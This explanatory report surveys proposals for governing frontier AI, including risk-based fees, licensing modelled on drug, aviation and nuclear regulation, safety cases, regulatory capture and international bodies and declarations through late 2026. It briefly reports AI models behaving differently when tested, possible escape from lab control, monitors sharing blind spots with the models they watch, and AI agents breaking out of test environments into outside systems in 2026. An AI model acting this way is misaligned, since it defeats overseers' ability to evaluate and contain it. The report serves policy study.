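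Trout proposed in a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), that the government should act as insurer of last resort for harm too large for any private insurance pool, and charge developers a fee based on their risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in surveys designed to reward honest answers, and the fees would help fund safety research. Developers would pay before any harm occurred, so the fee would deter risk-taking even if a catastrophe left no one to collect compensation. Tran questions whether the public should underwrite private AI risk at all. States underwrite vaccines and some energy sources because those clearly produce public goods, but it is less obvious that a commercial AI model does.

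A risk-based fee depends on an accurate estimate of the risk. In the example, the true risk is 1%, so an accurate fee would be $10 billion, and halving the risk would save the company $5 billion. If the experts put the risk at 0.1%, the fee would be $1 billion, halving the risk would save only $0.5 billion, and the company would again decline the $2 billion precaution. An overestimate could drive out a developer whose work was worth the risk. Where damages cannot deter and no one can set a sensible fee, a government can still require developers to obtain a licence before they proceed.

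## Lessons from other dangerous industries: licences, inspection and audits

Companies may sell most products until somebody shows that they are dangerous, but an applicant for a licence must first show that the product is safe. American law requires this for new drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors, and most proposals for licensing frontier AI borrow from those regimes.

### What an AI developer would have to show

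The best-known early design comes from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics. They proposed three building blocks:

- **Standards.** Safety experts, researchers, companies and consumer representatives work out what safe development requires, and governments can later turn the results into law.
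- **Registration and reporting.** Developers tell a regulator what they are building. The regulator can order audits, and the law protects whistleblowers.
- **Enforcement.** A supervisory authority can publicise violations, fine developers and, at the strict end, require a licence.

A 2023 paper proposed licensing only for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that weaker tools could not control. It said licensing might be too heavy a burden for the models then on sale. A deployment licence would resemble drug approval, since the developer would show that a finished model met the standards before releasing it widely. But thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers use models internally before they sell them, so the paper also considered a development licence. This could require security against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each new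 training run.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes the application itself in more detail, following the procedure that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for aircraft:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, forecasts how its capabilities will grow and shows that agreed security measures are in place. The regulator then authorises training or refuses.
2. During training, the regulator lists the conditions for legal release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
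3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets out how the developer may deploy it and what safety measures must continue.

Under Anderljung and colleagues' scheme, what a regulator could refuse would depend on a model's assessed risk. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would face no extra restrictions. If testers found no severe danger but remained unsure, the developer would monitor the model closely for perhaps a year. A model that could help design vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers. A model that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be deployed at all, and its developer should consider deleting it. The paper did not specify which agency would decide.

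ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a campaign group that opposes building superintelligence, is much stricter. Developers would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. Data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence and have to check who their customers are. Companies that build on a licensed model would need an application licence naming the purpose and sector. The data-centre threshold is low enough that roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips reach it at peak speed, and a data centre of that size would take three years to train a model at the 10^25 limit. The rule would make it hard to hide a large training run by splitting it between sites, but it would also cover many universities and businesses with no plans to build a frontier model.

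ControlAI would also ban some systems, including those that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and those that improve other AI systems. Read literally, the second ban covers the common practice of using one model to write code or training data for another. Commissioners from both parties, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would run the agency. Industry fees could fund it, and a board of experts could order a dangerous model shut down.

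### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

American drug licensing grew out of disasters. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 a company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law made firms submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but gave the agency only 60 days to object. After thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

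The manufacturer carries the whole burden of proof. The FDA employs its own doctors, chemists and statisticians to reanalyse the company's data. Since 1992, industry fees have helped pay for their work. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide, and the United States had only 17 known cases of the birth defects it caused. But trials can miss slow or rare harms. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

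Delay also harms patients. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and that patients had lost more from missing out on new drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. Other economists attributed part of the fall to causes outside the law, since fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too. Either way, regulators have reason to be overcautious, because it is usually easier to identify the people harmed by a bad drug than those a delayed drug would have helped.

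An aircraft manufacturer must show that its design meets every requirement on a list agreed with the FAA. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Certifying a new type usually takes five to nine years. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. *Certified Safe* counted two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Certification accounts for only part of the low death toll before 2025, because pilot training, air traffic control and independent accident investigations also contribute to safety.

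A reactor operator must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reasonable assurance that the plant will adequately protect the public. The commission has its own technical staff and stations inspectors at every plant. Its guidance also covers how to validate the computer models that predict a reactor's behaviour in an accident, including by comparing their predictions with experimental data. No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released in a commercial reactor accident. But licensing is slow. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for certification of its first design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023, after spending more than $500 million. When such delays keep coal plants running, the air pollution kills people whose deaths are not counted in nuclear safety records. In May 2025 the president ordered the commission to decide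 on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

Aviation's safety record provides much better evidence about how well regulation works than nuclear power's does, because a country with about a hundred reactors could go decades without a serious accident under either good or mediocre regulation. Frontier AI is more like nuclear power in this respect.

### When the manufacturer certifies itself: the Boeing 737 MAX

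Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. In each crash, a false reading set it off repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and correct the fault within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and had a financial reason to play down the system, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the new model required simulator training. It also made MCAS much more powerful late in development, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change.

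The engineers who approved parts of the design for the FAA worked for Boeing, which controlled their pay and careers. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have up to 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months later.

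Delegation had worked tolerably for decades, and an agency without enough specialists has little choice but to use the company's. But the FAA lacked the independent knowledge to notice when a routine item had become critical. An AI regulator would start with a worse version of this weakness, because developers change models often and understand them less well than Boeing understood its aircraft.

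### Safety cases

A list of requirements covers only the dangers its writers thought of. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue that the whole system is safe en, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The table condenses an illustration from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which did not present it as sufficient for a real model.

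| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone with a free account can use the model online. An AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. The case expires once the model improves by more than a set margin. |
| Claim | The chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million a year. |
| Argument | The model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it falls short of every dangerous capability that experts have identified. |
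| Evidence | Capability tests, attacks by outside testers, the experts' reasons for each limit, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add. |

The evidence in the example cannot establish the number in the claim. Showing such a low rate with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 30 million years without a disaster. Aircraft engineers arrive at tiny probabilities by combining the measured failure rates of independent parts. If two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 attempts and their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 100 million. This calculation seldom works for AI safeguards, because a trick that gets past a model's refusals may also get past the monitor. The same reasoning failed for the 737 MAX because a flight-control system depended on one sensor.

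Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, make the broader criticism that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but use it mainly to justify release. In other industries, the case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, and test flights without crashes are only part of the evidence. For AI, a full safety case would have to defend the choice of training data and methods as well as the test results.

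Even a safety case that covers a system's whole life can be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a defence ministry team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with another company as independent adviser. The safety case missed the main dangers, and Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety", in which people assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and produced long, obscure documents to confirm it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

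### Can good organisation prevent accidents?

BAE Systems and Boeing both had procedures, specialists and outside reviewers. Sociologists disagree about whether better organisation can reliably prevent failures like theirs.

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at Three Mile Island, that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safeguards can increase the risk by adding complexity. Managers also face conflicting demands, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

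Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict this prediction, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. Leaders in these organisations put safety ahead of output, crews trained constantly, and important tasks had backups. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most, and on a carrier even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

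Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had gone off by accident, which seemed to support high reliability theory, but the archives contained many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the Thule radar station in Greenland. The air force kept bombers flying there as a safeguard, so that a crew could report whether the station had been attacked, but if one of the bombs had exploded in the crash, it would have looked like a Soviet attack.

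Sagan thought the evidence favoured Perrow, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war is some evidence for high-reliability theory. He also found that organisations learned less from close calls than the theory predicts, because people hid them to avoid blame or took them as proof that the safeguards worked.

For an AI company, high-reliability theory suggests letting any engineer halt a training run, rewarding staff who report mistakes and rehearsing shutdowns. Perrow's theory suggests loosening the system by releasing models in stages and making AI agents wait for approval before they change other systems. It also gives a reason to distrust layers of AI monitors, especially if they derive from the model they watch and share its blind spots. Sagan's findings suggest that outsiders should investigate near misses. A company could do all of this at once. The disagreement is over whether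 some AI systems would be so complex and fast that no company should run them. Feakins and colleagues reject the suggestion, which they find in AI safety research, that evidence about a company's culture matters only for less capable systems. They think it may matter more as systems become more powerful and harder to understand.

### How regulators get captured, and whether private ones would do better

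Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its rules come to serve the firms it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971. A few firms each stand to gain a lot from changing a rule, so they organise and lobby, while each member of the public has too little at stake to bother. Capture rarely requires bribery, because regulators depend on the industry for information, belong to the same professional circles and may hope to work there later. Strict rules can also help established firms by keeping competitors out. If a licence costs $50 million to obtain, an established company can afford it and a new competitor may not, which is one reason some critics suspect that talk of catastrophe serves large firms. To limit capture, Anderljung and colleagues suggest waiting periods before regulators may join the industry, rotation of staff, independent experts and a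 wide range of interest groups in rule-making.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose handing much of the work of regulating AI to private regulators. Governments would set the outcomes they want, license private regulators able to deliver them, and require every AI developer to hire one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how strict they were, since any that missed the government's targets could lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope competition would draw money and talent into inventing better ways to control AI, which governments find hard to do themselves.

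In Hadfield and Clark's main example, the government wants confidence that frontier models do not help terrorists make biological weapons. It sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert group decides which testers qualify, based on whether their methods justify high confidence that a model would withstand the best available attacks. The group tightens its criteria as it learns.

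The example also shows the main difficulty, which is that a government cannot judge private regulators by counting catastrophes that have not happened, as it could remove the licence of one whose clients' self-driving cars crash too often. The expert group must judge the testers' methods instead, and needs much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to supply. Hadfield and Clark also accept that two or three AI companies could not sustain a competitive market in regulators. A tester with three clients would lose a third of its income if it offended one of them. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models the incentives of private regulators, also raises the possibility that AI companies would buy the regulators.

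Independent verification organisations check whether an AI system meets a set of requirements but do not write the rules. California has created a voluntary designation for them, and Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. At present AI companies mostly choose and pay their own evaluators, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get the top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency could try another, and risky securities ended up with the top rating.

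To prevent this, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they examine. The authors work for organisations concerned with AI evaluation and so have a stake in the market, but good experimental evidence supports the principle. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for about half of a group of factories subject to pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

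AI evaluation has nothing as simple as a pollution meter for checking an auditor's work. Separate funding also would not stop evaluators from sharing the companies' views, because the pool of evaluators is small and overlaps with the companies' own staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that these shared views could create a "monoculture".

### Regulating models, uses or companies

Licensing schemes for AI models usually rely on a threshold of training compute, which quickly becomes outdated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a fixed threshold will eventually cover ordinary models and small firms that cannot afford to comply. It can also miss systems whose abilities come from reasoning for longer when they are used, a weakness that Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also stresses.

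Regulating how AI is used lets the burden vary with the setting. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts emails and screens job applicants, where only the screening may need an independent check. They want evaluators to examine deployed systems as well as models, because the same model can behave differently with different tools, users and safeguards. Regulating uses suits harms such as discrimination and faulty medical advice, but it does little to prevent catastrophe, because terrorists will not apply for permission and a model could escape control inside the laboratory before anyone has put it to use.

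Rules for companies can apply at that earlier stage, requiring good security, protection for whistleblowers and a fresh review whenever a developer gives a model new tools or more time to reason. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) supports such rules as a foundation but lists several weaknesses. They work badly when many separate groups share responsibility or when anyone can download a model, they may favour established firms, and they can become box-ticking exercises. For catastrophic risk, the most defensible approach is probably to place duties on the few companies able to build the most capable models and to require stricter approval for any model that shows dangerous capabilities, however much compute was used to train it.

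### What does not carry over to AI

If a regulator took as long to approve a frontier model as the FAA takes to certify a new airliner, it would still be reviewing an application filed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Developers also keep changing a model after release, so approval of one version gives little assurance about the next. To decide faster, the regulator would have to hire more people with rare skills or trust more of the companies' own work, as the FAA came to do with Boeing.

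Tests of AI also predict performance in use less well than tests of drugs or aircraft do. A drug trial works because later patients' bodies resemble those of the people in the trial, and a wing obeys the same physics in service as on the test rig. Millions of users try things with a frontier model that its testers never considered, and the model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. *Certified Safe* identifies two of the main obstacles to its scheme as writing a complete list of safety requirements and designing reliable experiments for each. Another is that a company can quietly use an unapproved model internally and profit from it, which an airline could not do with an unapproved aircraft.

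Drug, aviation and nuclear regulators can also correct their mistakes. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine. Governments grounded the 737 MAX, and an operator can shut down a reactor. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But when Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on several websites within a week. Anyone could then copy them, and no inspector could have collected all the copies.

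## International bodies and agreements

National regulators have no power beyond their borders, but a model can be copied to another country in minutes. Even a country with excellent licensing laws would be exposed to a pathogen designed abroad with a model no regulator had examined. Most people who worry about catastrophic risk therefore want governments to cooperate. They disagree about what an international body should do, whether it has to be new, and how to bring in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

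### What an international body could do

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible bodies:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to reach a shared scientific view of the opportunities and risks.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance.
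- A Frontier AI Collaborative, run by governments and companies together, would develop or buy advanced AI for countries that lack it.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need for safety research on a large scale.

Ho and colleagues saw difficulties with all four. The commission would have to assess risks that have not yet appeared, and governments might politicise its work. The governance organisation would achieve little unless the main AI powers joined. The collaborative would spread technology that can also do harm, and the safety project might draw researchers away from the companies whose models most need their attention.

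*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them into seven functions: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, doing joint research, and distributing benefits or access. These functions require very different amounts of power. Scientists can write a joint report even if their governments distrust one another, but a body that enforces restrictions needs governments to accept inspections and sometimes obey its decisions.

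Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, would put most of these functions into one treaty system. States would first sign a convention that sets out shared aims and a procedure for making decisions. They would then negotiate protocols on particular subjects, starting with public safety. The safety protocol would divide AI into four tiers:

| Risk to the world | Rule |
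|---|---|
| Low | No international regulation |
| Higher | National licences based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Development only in a joint international laboratory |
| Extreme | No development until sufficient safety measures exist |

A political council would make the main decisions, with a scientific commission to advise it, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a procedure for settling disputes. A core group of states could start the protocol, but it would eventually have to cover every country. The hard part is deciding which tier a model belongs in before anyone has built it, and today's tests are a poor basis for that decision.

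### Why states accepted earlier bodies

Most of these proposals borrow from organisations that already exist. The table covers the five that come up most often.

| Body | What it can do | Why states accepted it | AI proposal that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 1988 | Assesses published research | Governments kept control over its summaries | Commission on Frontier AI |
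| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1957 | Inspects civilian nuclear sites and reports violations to the UN Security Council | They got help with nuclear power in return | The institution that Norway and Finland proposed in 2026 |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), 1947 | Sets standards and audits national regulators | Airlines cannot fly abroad without common rules | Advanced AI Governance Organisation |
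| CERN, the European physics laboratory, 1954 | Runs particle accelerators for its members | No European country could afford to keep up with the United States alone | AI Safety Project |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Substitutes were on the way, and staying out meant losing trade | The framework convention with protocols |

In the 1980s the Reagan administration preferred a climate panel of experts nominated by governments to an independent group of scientists. Governments still approve the summary of each major IPCC report line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the conclusions. Maas and Villalobos cite the AI policy researcher Huw Roberts, who points out that almost two decades of international assessments came before the IPCC. Climate scientists can also collect much of their own data, whereas AI companies hold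 most of the data on AI. An AI panel that took six or seven years over each major report, as the IPCC does, would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

The IAEA depends on a bargain made in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The agency's record is mixed. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991, and North Korea expelled them and went on to build a bomb. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. The agency keeps track of uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and physical. Whether advanced chips could play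 the same part in AI is a question of verification, or how parties to an agreement check that the others comply.

CERN does no military work and publishes its results. A joint project on AI safety could probably do much the same, but the laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues want for very dangerous systems could not publish freely without spreading the danger. It would also be expensive, since a single leading training run may cost roughly as much by 2027 as CERN's annual budget of a little over a billion Swiss francs. CERN also never had to persuade profitable companies to stop doing the same research.

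The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent. In 1985 states signed a convention to protect the ozone layer that set no limits on any chemical, and the protocol added limits two years later. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' costs. Members can tighten the schedule for chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals. But the circumstances were unusually favorable. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. The United States stood to gain from a phase-out even if no other country joined. AI also has few leading producers, but they have no safer substitute to sell. The 1992 climate convention also left binding targets to a later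 protocol, but the United States never ratified that protocol, agreed at Kyoto in 1997.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried once already to put a dangerous new technology under international control before an arms race could begin. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and license and inspect the rest. The permanent members of the Security Council could not veto punishments for cheating, and the United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working.

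The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls later. It saw Baruch's plan as a demand to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons for an unspecified time. The US government thought the Soviet proposal meant disarming on trust. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

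A country with a lead in AI would face the same problem over which step comes first. If it offers to stop once inspections are in place, its rivals must reveal their work while they are still behind. If it stops first, it may lose its lead to a state that cheats. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) found that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support, but that the support may be fragile and cynical. Some American officials backed the plan partly because they expected the Soviet Union to take the blame for refusing it. The plan's failure doesn't show that control is impossible, since the two countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty 22 years later, though by then each had thousands of warheads.

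### Certifying countries and enforcing standards through trade

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, tried to design a body that would not need every state to sign up at the start. It would work in three steps:

1. An international AI organisation sets minimum standards for how a government oversees civilian AI.
2. It audits governments against those standards and certifies the ones that pass. It does not license companies or models itself.
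3. Participating states refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialised AI chips to them.

The first two steps follow ICAO, which audits national aviation regulators and leaves them to inspect the airlines. Aviation also has something like the third step. If the American aviation regulator finds that a foreign counterpart falls below ICAO's standards, that country's airlines cannot add new flights to the United States. These airlines have influence at home, so their losses give the foreign government a strong reason to meet the standards.

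Auditing governments would spare companies from showing their secrets to an international agency. The trade measures also reward joining, so a small group could grow as the Montreal Protocol did. But they would be hard to apply, because a customs officer can recognise a refrigerator that contains a banned chemical but not a car whose designers used an unapproved model. Import bans might also conflict with world trade rules. Sanctions work best against countries that depend on trade with the group more than the group depends on trade with them. They might persuade a medium-sized state that hopes to attract a developer with loose rules, but would do much less to persuade the United States or China. The scheme also does not cover military AI.

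### One central body or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp looked for an answer in the history of trade, environmental and arms-control bodies. A central body has more political weight, avoids duplicated work, and is easier for poor countries to follow than a dozen forums with separate meetings. It can also stop states from taking each question to whichever forum suits them. But large organisations are slow and hard to reform. They also have to choose between strict rules, which keep states out, and rules that every state will accept, which tend to be weak. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than having many separate bodies.

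Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argued in *Global AI governance*, published in *International Affairs*, that rivalry over AI, badly functioning international institutions and disagreement about priorities make an ambitious new body unrealistic. They proposed strengthening existing bodies and improving coordination between them, which they argued would also make it easier to adapt as the technology changes. The OECD, the G7, the UN's telecommunication agency and technical standards organisations all work on AI already. Maas and Villalobos add that proposals for new bodies often underestimate how much governments now prefer to extend existing arrangements, and that US policy has moved towards non-binding agreements.

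The choice of international body also affects who has influence. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization of its own. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a 2025 paper by a group of mostly Chinese institutions and companies led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls for a system centred on the United Nations and argues that countries make others less willing to cooperate when they use export controls to gain an advantage. American officials see the same controls as a way to keep advanced chips from a rival, so they are unlikely to hand decisions about them to a body where China has strong influence.

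One central scientific panel and one register of serious incidents would be more useful than several competing ones, and governments give up little by taking part. For binding rules, however, a slow universal organisation might be worse than an agreement among the few states that have frontier developers or make AI chips, provided other states can join later. Roberts and colleagues are probably right about what governments will accept for now. But their approach depends on having time, because existing institutions have no authority to stop a dangerous project in a state that refuses to cooperate.

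### Summits and safety institutes, 2023 to early 2026

The series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) imposed no duties, but its signatories agreed that companies developing frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring its safety, including through testing.

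Later summits attracted more signatures but paid less attention to catastrophic risk. In February 2025, 58 countries signed a declaration in Paris in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. US Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security. A year later in India, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration on subjects from energy efficiency to economic growth. Its main safety measure is a voluntary, non-binding collection of shared tools and benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026).

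The more durable result of the early summits was a network of government testing bodies. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. Ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members test models together and compare methods so that each institute can interpret the others' results. The network cannot demand access to a model or block a release, and China was not a founding member. Still, it does part of what an international standards body would need to do, which supports the case for building on existing institutions.

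One binding treaty on AI exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It does not limit dangerous capabilities or provide for inspectors.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

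In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which has the power to make rules. The panel is the nearest thing yet to an IPCC for AI. Its members serve as individuals, and it does not deal with military AI. The Assembly approved their appointment in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In its preliminary report, the panel warned that conclusive evidence might come too late.

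The panel works faster than the IPCC. It published its first report in July 2026, a brief on the risks of losing human control in September, and another in November on helping countries test AI in their own languages. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the first report showed that safeguards were "trailing capabilities", according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. He welcomed the September brief in a statement reported in WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. The panel needs their help because it cannot compel companies to share unpublished test results.

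The first Global Dialogue took place in July 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. No summit of AI powers has had nearly as broad participation. But the dialogue is only a forum for discussion, and what governments say there does not bind them.

### The calls of autumn 2026

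Diplomacy sped up in September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal, whose text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It had 22 signatories that day, representing 20 states and the European Commission. They asked for three things:

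- Companies should test models before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region obtain expertise.
- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

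The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the signatories only asked others to explore the idea, without setting thresholds or granting anyone inspection rights. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the appeal was not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. By about 20 November, the list of signatories had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

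France led the next effort. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 people, in person and by video, including the leaders of Britain, Canada and Japan, the American treasury secretary and executives from seven AI companies. Some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Security, which the French presidency described as the first declaration of its kind to include commitments from companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out who promised what:

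| Who | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Developers | Publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks; help independent experts evaluate them; build in ways to interrupt them; strengthen internal oversight |
| Governments | Open confidential channels for whistleblowers; clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders |
| Both | Agree a common way to evaluate risks, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; put non-sensitive results in a public repository; improve warnings about serious incidents |

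The signatories also agreed to draw on the network of safety institutes and to study a separate mechanism for cooperation. The promise on cross-border harm addresses a gap in liability law, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, which suggests that even supporters do not expect a single set of rules. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers in support by about 20 November. On 23 November Macron put the total at 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders.

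Macron gave that figure in a video message to a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, which the UN and the Barbadian government co-hosted. He argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before entering a market. His proposal resembles that of Trager and colleagues, but would apply to companies instead of countries. If the European Union adopted the idea, the Paris Call could gain force without a treaty, since few developers would want to lose European customers.

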